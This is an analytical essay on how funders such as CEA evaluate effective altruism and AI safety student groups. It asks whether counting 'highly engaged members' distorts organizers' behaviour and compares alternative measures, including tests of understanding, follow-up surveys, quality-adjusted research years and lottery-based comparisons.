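A target is fairly safe when the easiest way to reach it is also useful. Employers, not organizers, decide who gets an interview, so the interview count CEA planned to use in 2018 was harder to inflate than a count of highly engaged members. An organizer could raise the interview count by helping members write better applications, which may be what the funder wanted. She could also push members to apply for unsuitable jobs, as CEA feared, but employers would reject many of those applications.

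A target can also help a group that has neglected follow-up. If the organizers in the table had been spending 4 hours a week on follow-up and 16 on discussion, they would have had 4 highly engaged members, with an average of 2.7 still involved two years later. A target that got them to spend 8 hours on follow-up would have raised those numbers to 8 and 4. But a funder who sets the same target for every group may help some and harm others. With a target of 14 highly engaged members, these organizers would switch to 14 hours of follow-up and 6 of discussion, and the average still involved after two years would rise from 2.7 to 3.5. A group that had been splitting its hours evenly would make the same switch, and its average would fall from 4.2 to 3.5.

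The pressure also varies between groups. CEA estimated that top campuses were already meeting its benchmark of eight in 2021, so organizers there could have continued with little change. A group with seven has the strongest reason to reconsider whether a borderline student counts. A group with two might ignore the benchmark as out of reach, or might reorganize all its work around meeting it.

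## How organizers responded, and how strong the evidence is

Between 2021 and 2023, several people who ran student groups or knew them well described organizers hurrying the keenest students along, losing touch with the others and welcoming quick agreement. Organizers under pressure to report highly engaged members might well behave like this. But only one of the three fullest accounts attributes this behavior to counting such members, and its author wrote as an outsider.

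### Hurrying the keenest students

Ashley Lin was helping run the introductory course at the University of Pennsylvania's EA group when she wrote *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021). She thought eight weeks of short weekly meetings were too slow for students who were excited from the start, because some might lose interest and others would take longer to begin useful work. She hadn't been impressed by the course she took herself, and thought she might have drifted away from EA if she hadn't gone to a retreat a couple of months later.

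According to Lin, organizers commonly put the most promising applicants in one section and gave it their best facilitator. They judged promise from only an application form and perhaps a half-hour conversation, so a strong student could spend all eight weeks in a weaker section. Yale's organizers, who had relied on similar evidence, found no sign that their interview scores predicted who would become involved.

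Lin proposed a three-week course, mainly to find the most promising students. Organizers would then "aggressively reach out to them" with one-on-one meetings, invitation-only events and introductions to people in the movement. She acknowledged that they might miss some promising students this way. She also proposed fitting all the readings into a weekend retreat, but worried that people who weren't very interested, or who wanted to promote a pet cause, might derail the discussions. Such people tended to drop out of the ordinary course, which she thought was often a good thing. However, organizers can't tell from attendance alone whether a student who dropped out was bored or a thoughtful critic.

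Lin wanted new members to start "producing value sooner" and did not mention funders or targets. She remembered staying up all night to read the 80,000 Hours website when she first found it. She also made a fair case for the slower course, which gives students time to discuss the arguments with others and look for holes in them. She said she would be a bit suspicious of herself if she changed careers after a three-day retreat.

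A commenter, Mauricio, doubted that students could properly absorb ideas like the moral importance of animals from brief summaries. But a faster course doesn't have to be much shallower. Another organizer's group ran a four-week course and raised the weekly workload from about 2.5 hours to 4, so students spent about 16 hours on it instead of the 20 an eight-week version would have taken. The group thought students found four weeks easier to commit to, though it had not tested the two versions against each other.

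One of the main organizers of the University of Chicago's EA group did use the funders' vocabulary in a comment. The organizer defended the weekly meetings because students had to keep attending while busy, as they would after college, and this could help organizers "filter for potential HEA". So at least one organizer thought about newcomers in terms of the category that CEA counted. But the organizer didn't say that any money depended on it, and was arguing to keep part of the slow course that Lin wanted to replace.

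### Doubters and the merely curious

*Bad omens in current community building*, published in May 2022, makes the most direct case against the count. Theo Hawking, who wrote it, had known about effective altruism for years before university but avoided the local group because its friendliness seemed forced. Hawking later got to know some older members of the movement, and reported meeting student organizers who read from prepared scripts or kept notes on conversations in a contact database without asking. One organizer admitted that they would "kind of want to" use a series of persuasion tactics on a new student if it would produce an AI safety researcher.

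Hawking's evidence about how groups treat doubters is second-hand. A friend at another university took the introductory course, and the organizers invited him to criticize the basic arguments in the first session. They thanked him but had no satisfying reply, then built on the claims he had disputed in later sessions. Another friend had a career that 80,000 Hours recommends and liked the ideas, but felt she couldn't be only partly involved.

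Hawking blamed the way a goal changes as people pass it on. The movement's leaders wanted it to grow while keeping its good judgment and its ability to coordinate. Organizers who had been at university for a year or so heard only that they should produce more highly engaged members. Such an organizer might rather spend an hour with a trusting newcomer than with a sceptical one. Over time the movement would contain more trusting people and fewer sceptics, although the sceptics might be better at setting priorities, a skill the movement's leaders said it lacked.

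Alice and Bob are invented, and Hawking called this part of the argument speculative. One commenter replied that it is just as easy to imagine a sceptic who joins EA and an aimless believer who goes to another stall at the freshers' fair. Hawking pointed out that if groups were driving sceptics away, things might look much as they do now, because people who leave after one talk rarely explain why. That is a good reason to look for evidence, but it also means that how groups look now doesn't support either side.

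James, who worked for the Global Challenges Project, an organization that ran workshops for students, thought Hawking was right about the behaviour but probably wrong about the cause. Most organizers he knew had a few hours a week for the group on top of their university work, and he thought they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. He said it would be "super bad" if funders were putting a lot of pressure on organizers to produce highly engaged members, but he hadn't got that impression from them, and he asked for examples of it. He thought most groups were too small and chaotic to be good at optimizing for anything.

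If James is right, dropping the count would do little for Alice, because the organizers would still be short of time. He suggested giving groups more resources so that they could talk to people like her. But an organizer with only three spare hours has to choose whom to meet, and a target would give her another reason to choose Bob.

Another commenter had talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Pennsylvania and Columbia. Most of them knew well that an engaged member is not necessarily a capable one, and said they were aiming for good research, jobs and new projects. The commenter admitted that the organizers might have cared about other things when talking to someone else.

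Jamie Bernardi, who had been organizing in Cambridge since 2015, gave Hawking more support. At a freshers' fair, he and others at a stall near the EA one overheard about ten groups of three people saying they thought EA was a cult. That is about 30 of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed, although others may have thought the same and said nothing. Bernardi also thought membership had become all or nothing, and his best guess was that the historical focus on highly engaged members was why nobody had come up with lighter ways to take part. This is the closest any experienced organizer comes to blaming the count of highly engaged members for something a group failed to do.

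Dave, a former president of Columbia University's EA group, gives the best first-hand example of neglect in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). In the last week of an introductory course, he asked his five students which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety. He pushed the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

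Dave later concluded that something had probably gone wrong in the course, because neither of those two students had a background in AI. A commenter replied that two out of five was not strong evidence of groupthink. If a quarter of students would choose AI safety after thinking carefully for themselves, at least two in a class of five would do so 37% of the time. Dave's account of his own follow-up is more convincing, because he was there and it doesn't make him look good.

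### Agreeing before understanding

Dave had been an eager newcomer himself. Three months after getting involved, he went to San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat for organizers. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He often didn't know enough to do more than nod, and he had no time to read the counterarguments. He went home believing it too, and soon after became president of the Columbia group.

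Dave found that people in EA rewarded him socially for holding this view and rarely asked him why he held it, but expected him to justify himself when he began to doubt it. He blamed retreats, deference and social pressure for this. He did not blame member counts, although he described the groups he knew best as "factories" for producing people who wanted to reduce existential risk. He separately objected to organizers' pay because it was odd for a college club, could bring bad publicity and probably added little to what organizers achieved.

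Commenters reported very different experiences. One had helped restart a university group, then left because the other members wouldn't engage with criticism of the case for AI safety. Another found Dave's description of retreats almost disconcertingly familiar. But some said senior people in the movement had pressed them for reasons, or had taken them less seriously for agreeing on weak grounds. Someone who had attended courses at Ivy League universities had heard fairly sophisticated discussion there. One commenter suggested that the problem lay more with students and group leaders than with senior people, which would explain some of the disagreement.

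The head of CEA's university groups team replied that her team had been worrying about this for some time. She said it tried to check that organizers understood the arguments they repeated, partly by raising counterarguments in interviews. According to her, the team most often declined to support a group because its organizers agreed with EA ideas without really understanding them. If so, CEA was screening out some of the people Dave was worried about. She acknowledged that the team made mistakes in screening, and that CEA sometimes accepted people who didn't yet understand an important argument because it expected students to still be learning.

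She also apologized to Dave, who had been to one of CEA's own retreats. She called retreats "high-variance" but defended them for giving people time to think about how to act on big ideas. Her first few had been intense and had often left her feeling she didn't belong, though she didn't regret going. She thought people should have another community to go back to that would challenge what they had heard.

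The philosopher William MacAskill was more willing to consider the role of measurement. In a comment on Dave's essay, he wrote that people want their local group to succeed, and that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He was suggesting how counting could worsen social pressure, and didn't say he had seen this happen in a particular group. His main proposal was to give AI safety its own movement, so that EA could go back to asking how to do the most good.

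### Other reasons organizers might behave this way

Organizers could have done all this without a target. The other explanations make different predictions, at least in principle:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| A count used as a target | Organizers change what they do when the target arrives | One organizer thought about newcomers in CEA's terms; nobody describes a change |
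| Belief that the work is urgent | Organizers push hard even if nobody is counting | Several people gave this as their motive |
| Inexperience | Organizers behave better as they learn | Two people regretted their early efforts |
| Pay | Unpaid organizers push less | One unpaid group had no such trouble, but it also ran no course |
| Imitation | Habits spread between groups, whoever funds them | Organizers copied courses, retreats and one-on-one meetings |
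| Who writes critiques | The published accounts are worse than the typical group | Several commenters described healthier groups |

Belief in urgency has the most direct support. Lin wanted students to do useful work sooner, and the organizer who was tempted to use persuasive moves on a student was thinking about how important the job was. James recalled that when he first got into EA, he did outreach badly, arguing with people because so much suffering seemed to depend on their agreeing. People who care about a message can behave like this in any movement. One commenter had led Bible study groups that invited discussion but never really approved of it. He found it hard to allow disagreement while also pointing out what he thought were the best answers.

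However, organizers' stated motives don't rule out a funder's influence. CEA wanted more highly engaged members because its staff also thought the work was important. An organizer who shared that belief would likely try to increase that number without feeling pressured.

Inexperience made it harder for organizers to handle doubts. Hawking was alarmed that some student group leaders had known about EA for less than ten months. CEA's accelerator required at least one organizer to have spent 25 hours with EA ideas. A commenter doubted that this was enough to answer difficult questions without sounding rote. CEA staff replied that 25 hours was a minimum, that they screened for more than that, and that some excellent organizers had come straight from an introductory course. Dave also became president within months of taking his introductory course.

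Dave thought his unflattering description of the introductory course was most accurate when a new, excited organizer ran it. But nobody compared new organizers with experienced ones. Hawking expected older groups to be more careful, but said this was a guess.

Pay might make organizers work harder at whatever they were already doing, or it might draw them towards views they thought the funder liked. At the rates Open Philanthropy quoted for US undergraduates, an organizer working 15 hours a week all year could have earned roughly $17,000 to $30,000, though most grantees worked 15 hours or less. Dave called his pay "outrageous" but said it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. Another paid organizer at least doubled the time they spent on their group after getting funding, and felt more responsible for running it well.

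The organizer who had left after restarting a group was "quite certain" that CEA would have paid them too if they had lied and claimed to prioritize AI safety. They never tried it, so this is evidence of what an organizer believed, not of what CEA rewarded. Organizers who believe it may still change what they say. Another commenter argued that a paid organizer might also come to hold the favoured view sincerely, to avoid the discomfort of promoting something they didn't believe. In both cases the money would reward an opinion, and that incentive could remain even if a funder stopped counting members.

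The head of CEA's university groups team said that being paid had let her spend time on her own student group instead of on part-time jobs. By 2023 CEA gave stipends only to organizers who asked for them, and was considering ending the stipends. It held back part of each stipend until the end of the semester, when it checked that the organizer had met its requirements. She did not say what the requirements were, so it is unclear whether any were numerical.

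Groups with different organizers did such similar things because organizers imitated one another. Dave held a retreat for students from four universities because he felt good organizers were supposed to. He was unhappy afterwards that he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously, though he knew this wasn't meant to be the goal. Organizers from Stanford's group also visited other campuses. Lin worked alongside two of them for several weeks at Pennsylvania and learned how they ran one-on-one meetings and weekly dinners. She warned against expecting too much from such visits, because most of the other visits had seemed to go less well, and she had already known one of the visitors and had about 20 hours a week to spare.

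Imitation also makes the other explanations harder to test. If one group changes its habits to reach a target, grows quickly and becomes a model for others, the groups that copy it will behave the same way even without targets of their own. Finding the same behaviour at an unfunded group would therefore not rule out targets as a cause.

Finally, the people who write critiques aren't typical. Hawking had been put off by a student group, and Dave said his tone reflected his disillusionment and sense of betrayal. Happy members have less reason to write about their group. But students who leave after one meeting seldom write anything, and organizers who still depend on a grant may prefer to keep quiet. One commenter had spoken to several organizers who knew about these problems but felt guilty about telling friends at other groups that those friends were doing harm. The published record could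 therefore make groups look worse or better than they are.

### Groups under less pressure

A fair test would compare similar groups with and without a target count, or the same groups before and after they adopted one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The few informal comparisons involve too many other differences to isolate the target's effect.

The organizer of a small EA group at the University of Waterloo had seen none of the problems that Dave described. The group had grant money for events such as an AI governance hackathon, but nobody got paid. It didn't run an introductory course or try to turn students into EAs. Members worked on projects such as a cheap air purifier, whether or not they identified with the movement. The lack of pay could explain the difference, but so could the lack of a course where someone might push a conclusion.

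CEA's online course is a slightly better comparison, because students discuss similar material without a local group to impress. One facilitator, who had decided against starting a group in Cyprus, said students felt free to defend their own views and went on to work on climate change, biological risks and new charities as well as AI safety. This fits Dave's view that social pressure was the problem. But the facilitator was judging their own sessions, and students who choose an online course may already be less interested in joining a community.

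Aaron, who started Yale's EA group in 2014, often met people who suspected that EA was after their money, although he wrote all his own messages and had no connection to the wider movement. He thought that asking students to give away large amounts of money was enough to make them suspicious. In 2022 Hawking reported hearing a similar suspicion, that EA wanted to trick students into signing away their future income. Because this suspicion predates the emphasis on highly engaged members, it is poor evidence against that emphasis.

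Dave's belief that AI safety mattered most, and his wish to do what good organizers did, explain his choice better than the engagement count does. CEA's definition of a highly engaged member doesn't favour any particular cause, so an organizer trying to raise the count would have had as much reason to follow up with the two students who chose global health as with the two who chose AI safety. Dave's stipend also appears to have come from Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which based pay partly on hours.

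The two critical essays aren't fully independent either. Dave wrote that he began to change his mind after rereading *Bad omens in current community building* and other criticism, so Hawking's essay may have influenced which of his experiences he saw as mistakes. The critical first-hand accounts also cover only a handful of groups, whereas CEA's census counted about 80 university groups that ran an introductory course in 2022. These accounts show that some organizers sorted students by promise and neglected the less committed, but not how common this was.

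The evidence that engagement counts caused it is weaker. The Chicago organizer's filter and Bernardi's remark about the lack of lighter options suggest that the category of highly engaged members affected how some organizers thought. CEA's 2021 apology for the insecurity its old grants had caused is better evidence that tying money to results put people under stress, but it doesn't show that they treated students differently as a result. None of the organizers described neglecting a student because a grant depended on a number. On this evidence, belief in the cause, inexperience and imitation probably mattered more, and the counts may have reinforced them.

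That judgment might not hold for groups today. The complaint persists. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) sees serious reasons to worry that the movement has become less truth-seeking, and connects this with CEA's focus on growth. But the detailed accounts from student organizers predate October 2024, when CEA set its pilot groups their yearly goal for highly engaged people. Organizers in those groups have a much more definite number to aim for than Dave or Lin described, so a count could affect them more.

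## Measuring what lasts: learning, retention and later work

When students at the University of British Columbia started an AI safety group, they hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because of it, and 15 more would be taking the subject more seriously. After one academic year, they reported a leadership team of 12, about 50 participants and over 150 people on Slack. These figures beat almost all their expectations, but *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* says the original goals were worded too vaguely to measure success against.

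Five other kinds of evidence relate more closely to goals like these. The table gives rough estimates of what collecting each would take for the hypothetical group, in which 60 students started the course.

| Evidence | Work involved | Earliest useful result | Easy way to inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | About 40 hours of marking | End of the course | Coach students in model answers |
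| Follow-up of everyone who started | About 75 hours, plus a small reward each | Six months, then two years | Lose touch with disappointing cases |
| Members' view of how organizers treated them | A few hours, ideally an outsider's | End of the course, then a year later | Ask only the people who stayed |
| Work produced | About an hour of an expert's time per piece | Six months to a year | Split one project into several |
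| Judgement of mentors or employers | 10 to 15 minutes per person | One to several years | Choose friendly judges |

### What students learned

Students on an AI safety course could write a page before the first session and another after the last, explaining whether they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and giving the best objection to their own view. Someone would remove the names and dates and shuffle the pages, and two people who hadn't taught the course would mark them. At ten minutes a page, the marking would take 40 hours. Students who dropped out should be asked for the second page too, or the average will rise simply because weaker students left.

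The objection is the most informative part. Dave, the former Columbia organizer, would probably have done badly on it just after his San Francisco retreat. A well-informed critic, whom most engagement counts leave out, could get full marks. In a stricter version, students argue the sceptic's case and actual sceptics judge whether they would endorse the argument.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2021), an organization that helps people into careers in animal protection, included a 30-point test in a nine-week online course. Of the 161 people it invited to enroll, 120 completed at least 10% of the course, 42 completed all of it, and 54 completed at least 90% and scored 20 or more on the test. Only the count of 54 depends on what people understood, and a final score doesn't show how much they knew before the course.

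Organizers could raise scores by giving students a list of standard objections to memorize. This would be harder if the test asked students to assess an article they hadn't seen. A good score also doesn't show that a student will act on the ideas, so a funder who cares about careers would still need to follow up with students later.

Learning tests may also be fairer to students whom attendance records undervalue. At the London School of Economics, the EA group found that applicants with higher scores for open-mindedness and commitment became less involved afterwards. One explanation in the discussion of *LSE EA's fellowship application scores* is that open-minded students would rather read widely than go to every social. A commenter suggested instead that the scores measured something other than what the organizers intended. If the first explanation is right, a group that judges itself by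 attendance undervalues some of its best students.

### What happened to everyone who started

A fair follow-up includes everyone who attended the first session. Organizers would contact them after six months and again after two years to ask what they are doing, whether the ideas affected any of their decisions and, if they left, why.

The number of people who reply matters a great deal. Suppose the hypothetical group surveys only its 40 finishers, 24 answer, and 12 of those say the course changed their plans. The organizers could report 50%. But they have no answers from the other 36 people who started, so the true share of all 60 starters could be anywhere from 20% (if none of the 36 changed plans) to 80% (if all did). With 50 replies, 15 of them positive, the range would narrow to 25–42%.

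Getting replies takes persistence. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people before an Australian EA conference and again six months after it. They sent an email, two reminders and a personal message, and rewarded each reply with a custom sticker and a 50 Australian dollar donation to a charity the respondent chose. About 42% still dropped out. The project cost roughly 4,000 Australian dollars and took roughly 100 hours for 78 completed follow-ups, or about 50 dollars and an hour and a quarter each.

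Public career profiles fill some of the gaps in survey data. Animal Advocacy Careers compared applicants' LinkedIn roles when they applied with their roles 7 to 13 months later, so it could include people who ignored the survey. The economist David Reinstein suggested having an outside rater compare the roles without knowing who had received the service. Profiles won't show what someone donates or how they chose a job. A group should ask members at sign-up for permission to check their profiles.

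Voluntary surveys tend to make a programme look better than it is. MATS received 123 replies to a survey of its alumni in late 2025. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. In the most recent cohort, a third of the 18 respondents reported a publication since the programme, compared with 83% of the 12 from an earlier cohort, who had more time to publish. MATS's table also puts 94% of the recent respondents at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs. Either these categories overlap almost completely or the table contains a coding error.

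Evaluators who follow up should ask people what they do, because impact can change while involvement stays the same. In the discussion of Fodor and Tidmarsh's survey, one commenter said that three years earlier they had been about as involved as anyone could be, donating half their income and helping to run a local group. They then switched from earning money to donate to leading a biosecurity team. They thought the new job did so much more good that they would probably refuse to go back even if they could donate five times as much as before.

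### How organizers treated members

Some complaints about student groups concern honesty, which the usual counts don't measure. A short anonymous survey could ask students whether organizers explained what they hoped members would do, whether anyone kept notes on them without asking, and whether they felt comfortable disagreeing. Students who quit should get it too. Someone outside the group should run it, since in a section of ten students, organizers may recognize who wrote each answer.

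The survey costs little, but two rounds would be better than one, because students may enjoy an intense retreat and only later feel that someone rushed them. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* reports anecdotal evidence that its 2022 residential programme for teenagers overwhelmed some of them. A count of how many students completed the programme would not have shown this.

General satisfaction is a poor substitute. Pivotal, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, reports that fellows rated it 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but notes that such scores "could be easily gamed" and aren't the same as research impact. They may also be insensitive to differences in quality. In early 2024 students gave Leaf's online courses an average of 9.0 when asked how likely they were to recommend them, even though Leaf had put much less effort into the AI curriculum. Leaf saw this as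 a sign that it could add courses quickly, but it could equally mean that friendly teenagers rate almost any course highly.

Even when the survey asks specific questions, organizers under pressure to get good answers could become more charming without becoming more honest, and members who have been misled may not know it. The survey is therefore more useful for detecting bad treatment than for ranking groups that treat their members well.

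### Work produced and people who can judge it

A group can also look at the work its members produce. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends research projects and written responses to government requests for comment on policy. It advises students to treat each response as a focused research project on one to three questions, perhaps with a professor supervising. A group could finish several responses in a year, and outsiders could read them.

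But students could inflate a count of documents by splitting one project into three papers or putting everyone's name on everything, and an AI model can now write much of a passable policy response. It would be harder to fool an expert who spent an hour on each piece and asked the students about it. A count would also rank a group with five poor papers above a group with one excellent paper, a mistake an expert would catch.

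Later mentors and employers see more than a single document shows. A funder could ask them how a former member compares with others at the same stage, and whether they would work with that person again. However, their opinions only cover members who went on to work with one, and they have biases. A mentor who wrote someone's reference has a reason to stand by it, and an employer in a small field may prefer people who share its views.

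These opinions matter especially when someone tries to put a price on a new researcher. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a research programme, used grant records to estimate that a year of training for an AI safety researcher cost $53,000, and found that the camp recruited researchers for a similar amount or less. It tentatively concluded that paying for new researchers through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical AI safety project, but an assessment of how good the researchers were could have changed that conclusion.

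### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a model intended to combine all these considerations. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which aims to make AI systems harder to fool with deliberately misleading inputs.

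For each participant, the model adds up a career:

QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the weight for the kind of researcher the person is likely to become, and A is their ability. The integral runs over 60 years. Inside it, L is the amount of research they do, R is the relevance of their topic, P is their productivity relative to its peak, D is the discount for later work, and K is the chance that they are still in the field. The programme's benefit is this total minus what the same person would have produced without the programme.

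In a simplified example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They would graduate in two years and work for 58 more. The programme raises the relevance of the research topic they choose from 0 to 1. If every other factor is 1, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten produce 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

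The center then worked through a large student group at a top university, modelled on groups such as MIT AI Alignment, with a budget of $350,000. The estimate changed a lot as the modellers added each set of assumptions:

| Assumptions added | QARYs |
|---|---|
| Number of students, each worth 1.16 QARYs | 180 |
| Chances of getting a PhD place or research job, and the weight of each role | 170 |
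| Ability and relevance of research topics | 980 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 50 |

The final figure is about 140 QARYs per million dollars, slightly below the 170 for paying a highly productive scientist to work on an important safety topic for a year.

Most of the inputs were quick guesses, informed by surveys of people who ran programmes and adjusted by the center's staff. A professor counts as ten scientists, and a PhD student or an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. When the modellers changed the gap between scientists and other roles by a factor of about three, the student group's estimated cost-effectiveness changed by at least that factor. They also thought a programme's impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics are relevant.

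The discount rate matters almost as much. The center valued research done a year from now at 20% less than research done today, because early work can shape a field while it is still small. At that rate, the simplified programme's 58-year career is worth 2.9 years of present research. At 5%, it would be worth nearly 17. Someone who thinks safety research will become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers need more advanced AI systems to study, would value a year of research today the same as 0.23 years of research eight years from now. Under the center's assumption, a year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now.

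In the center's models, a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produces 150 QARYs, three times as many as the student group does with $350,000. That result is hard to take literally. The center warned against taking its numbers out of context and presented the models as a starting point for discussion.

The model also counts only research, so it assigns no value to a member who goes into government, or to the student who left the hypothetical group for a career in biosecurity policy. A funder can't use it to compare two real groups without measuring the inputs for each, since organizers who supply their own guesses can get almost any answer they like. The model is probably most useful for showing which facts are worth collecting. For a research-focused group, the most important seem to be what roles members end up in and what they work on.

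### Comparing students with similar students

All these measures describe what happened to a group's students. To find out how much of it would have happened anyway, evaluators need to compare them with similar students who didn't take part.

The cleanest way to measure a course's effect is to draw lots for places when it is oversubscribed. Animal Advocacy Careers ran two such trials, inviting about half the applicants in each. One tested its online course, with 321 applicants, and the other tested hour-long careers calls, with 134. After six months, people offered a call reported more career-related action than those who were refused. For example, the share who said they had secured a new role that could help animals was about ten percentage points higher. People offered the course reported more changes to their career plans. Neither service clearly changed attitudes.

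However, people who had been refused were less likely to answer the second survey, so the remaining groups were no longer truly random. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of a similar size, none of them statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers called its results tentative, and Reinstein thought it should have been even more tentative. The trials did produce useful figures on staff time. The calls took 15 weeks to set up and run, compared with 10 for the course. Per applicant, the calls took about three and a half times as much staff time.

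A trial of careers would need more people than most groups have. The next table shows how many students each half of a lottery needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, if researchers can trace everyone:

| In a relevant career without and with a place | Students needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 690 |
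| 1% and 3% | About 770 |

If the hypothetical group had 120 applicants a year for its 60 places, it would need more than three years to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. At Fodor and Tidmarsh's drop-out rate, it would need nearly six. Several groups could pool their applicants, but they would have to run similar courses and record the same outcomes.

Groups that don't want to choose participants by lottery can compare the last applicants they accepted with the first they turned down, who should be nearly as promising. Leaf did this in 2023 for a residential programme with 755 applicants, adjusting statistically for the remaining differences. Three months later it found some positive changes, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost. Leaf's guess at the programme's cost-effectiveness fell to about a third of the previous year's, and it stopped running residentials. It expanded its online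 courses instead, partly because they cost only about £250 per student who completed the highest level. But the encouraging evidence for those courses was mostly students' own reports of changed plans, rather than a comparison with similar applicants who were turned down.

Evaluators can also use every applicant's score and look for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. It needs more applicants than a lottery, because admission and score are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. If scores follow a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, it needs about 2.75 times as many (for example, roughly 1,100 instead of 400). With either method, the result applies only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might gain much more from a course, or might have entered the field without it.

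A third option is to admit everyone but stagger the starts. Organizers would draw lots to decide who takes the course in the fall and who waits until spring, then test both halves in December. Yale's group had most of what this design requires when it promised surplus applicants a place in a later cohort, but it planned to give priority to students about to graduate and then to first-years, so the earlier and later cohorts would have differed before the course began.

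Staggering can't measure effects on careers, since by spring everyone has taken the course. It works much better for tests of learning. To detect an improvement of half a standard deviation, each half needs about 63 students, or 32 if scores on a test at the start correlate at 0.7 with scores at the end. With such a test, the hypothetical group's 60 students, 30 in each half, would almost be enough.

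Comparisons with people who simply didn't come are weaker. Fodor and Tidmarsh compared conference attendees with people from a mailing list, who before the conference already had far fewer friends in EA (4.9 on average, against 12.9 for attendees) and gave more money. Across 20 measures, only donations changed differently in the two groups, probably because some people on the list gave once a year, in June, and only the first survey covered that month.

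The survey may also have been too small to detect other effects. According to a calculator that Willem Sleegers built for the discussion, it had only a 23% chance of detecting a modest effect, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance. CEA's events team replied that much of a conference's value comes from a few people who change their plans. If one attendee in ten did so, that would be only about four of the 38 people who completed both surveys.

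One commenter considered accepting 30 extra people and then excluding 30 at random, but worried that this might remove speakers and volunteers and would hurt those left out. The survey's team also thought the drawbacks were too great, while another reader thought a good answer would justify them. The team preferred to compare attendees with people who had been accepted but couldn't come, although it would need to combine data from many conferences to find enough of them. Student groups could similarly compare participants with people who were accepted but had a timetable clash.

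### Spreading ideas or skills instead of membership

Any of these measures could show that a group helped students who never joined anything. Some people think groups should aim for this. Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, argues that people can promote EA ideas without promoting the people who hold them, just as they can recommend ideas from economics without vouching for economists. He helped build the EA network in Washington, DC, and would now like to stop describing EA as a community.

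Masley is writing about public communication, but a student group could take the same view. It would then care little about attendance or how many people are still involved. Instead, it would test understanding and ask former students whether the ideas had changed a real decision, such as where they donate or what thesis topic they chose. The student who left for biosecurity would count in full. The drawback is that organizers can't follow up with people who encountered the ideas without ever signing up for anything.

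Other organizers would rather teach skills. ML @ Berkeley, a machine-learning club at the University of California, Berkeley, has had about 50 members who spend 15 hours a week on courses and projects, some of which become published papers. Nobody gets paid, and the club accepts only about 7% of applicants. An AI safety group that copied it could show funders its members' work, but because the selection is so strict, many of the members would probably have done well anyway. Comparing members with rejected applicants would therefore matter more for such a group than for one that takes everybody.

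Students may also use their skills for purposes other than the group's. Oxford's organizers put research projects after an introductory safety course because they worried that they would otherwise train students who mainly wanted to make AI more powerful. A skills-based group would therefore need to record what its former members work on as well as how skilled they are.

It is also unclear whether student clubs are the right place for this training. A commenter on *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI safety* argued that clubs inevitably spend a lot of time on other things and might do better to send people to specialist programmes. A group that did so would depend on those programmes for its evidence and have to share the credit with them.

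*The Short Timelines Strategy* adds that the most impactful careers to come out of AI safety groups have often been the organizers' own. It advises organizers not to give up full-time research to do more organizing, and to choose activities that help their research, such as a reading group on papers they already wanted to read. A funder who evaluates the work a group produces would include the organizers' research, while a funder who counts new members would treat the time spent on it as lost to the group.

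## Reviewing a group without turning the count into a target

Test scores, follow-up surveys and mentors' opinions can all become targets if a group's grant depends on them. A funder can limit the damage with rules about who collects a measure, who sees it and when organizers find out which measure matters.

### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim discusses four strategies. A funder can keep the measure secret, leave part of it to chance, use several measures together, or choose the measure after the year is over. For a student organizer, the effects would be roughly these:

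| Strategy | Fairness | Trust | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Organizers with friends at the funder may find out | Nobody outside can check the decision | Organizers know the general goal at most |
| Randomization | Equally good groups may get different results | Better if an outsider runs the draw | Organizers know the options but not which will count |
| Several measures | More kinds of good work count | Organizers can see all the rules | It is harder to decide what to work on |
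| Choosing afterwards | The funder can favour groups it likes | Depends on who chooses and whether they give reasons | Organizers find out too late to adjust |

Because exam questions are secret, the sensible way to prepare is to learn the subject. Joris and colleagues asked organizers in CEA's 2022 accelerator to include a quiz on EA in their end-of-course surveys. Students beat the baseline, though the questions were fairly easy. But the organizers ran the survey, so they could have taught the answers if their stipends had depended on the scores. CEA could have prevented this by sending the questions straight to students and writing new ones each term, since organizers would soon learn the old ones.

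Choosing a measure at random reduces the temptation to game any one of them. Suppose a funder lists five measures in September and randomly picks one in June to evaluate the group. An organizer who spent all year inflating the count of engaged members would have only a one in five chance of benefiting. So would an organizer who honestly improved the group on one measure, which means random selection also weakens the incentive to do good work. That may not matter much for volunteers who want the group to succeed anyway.

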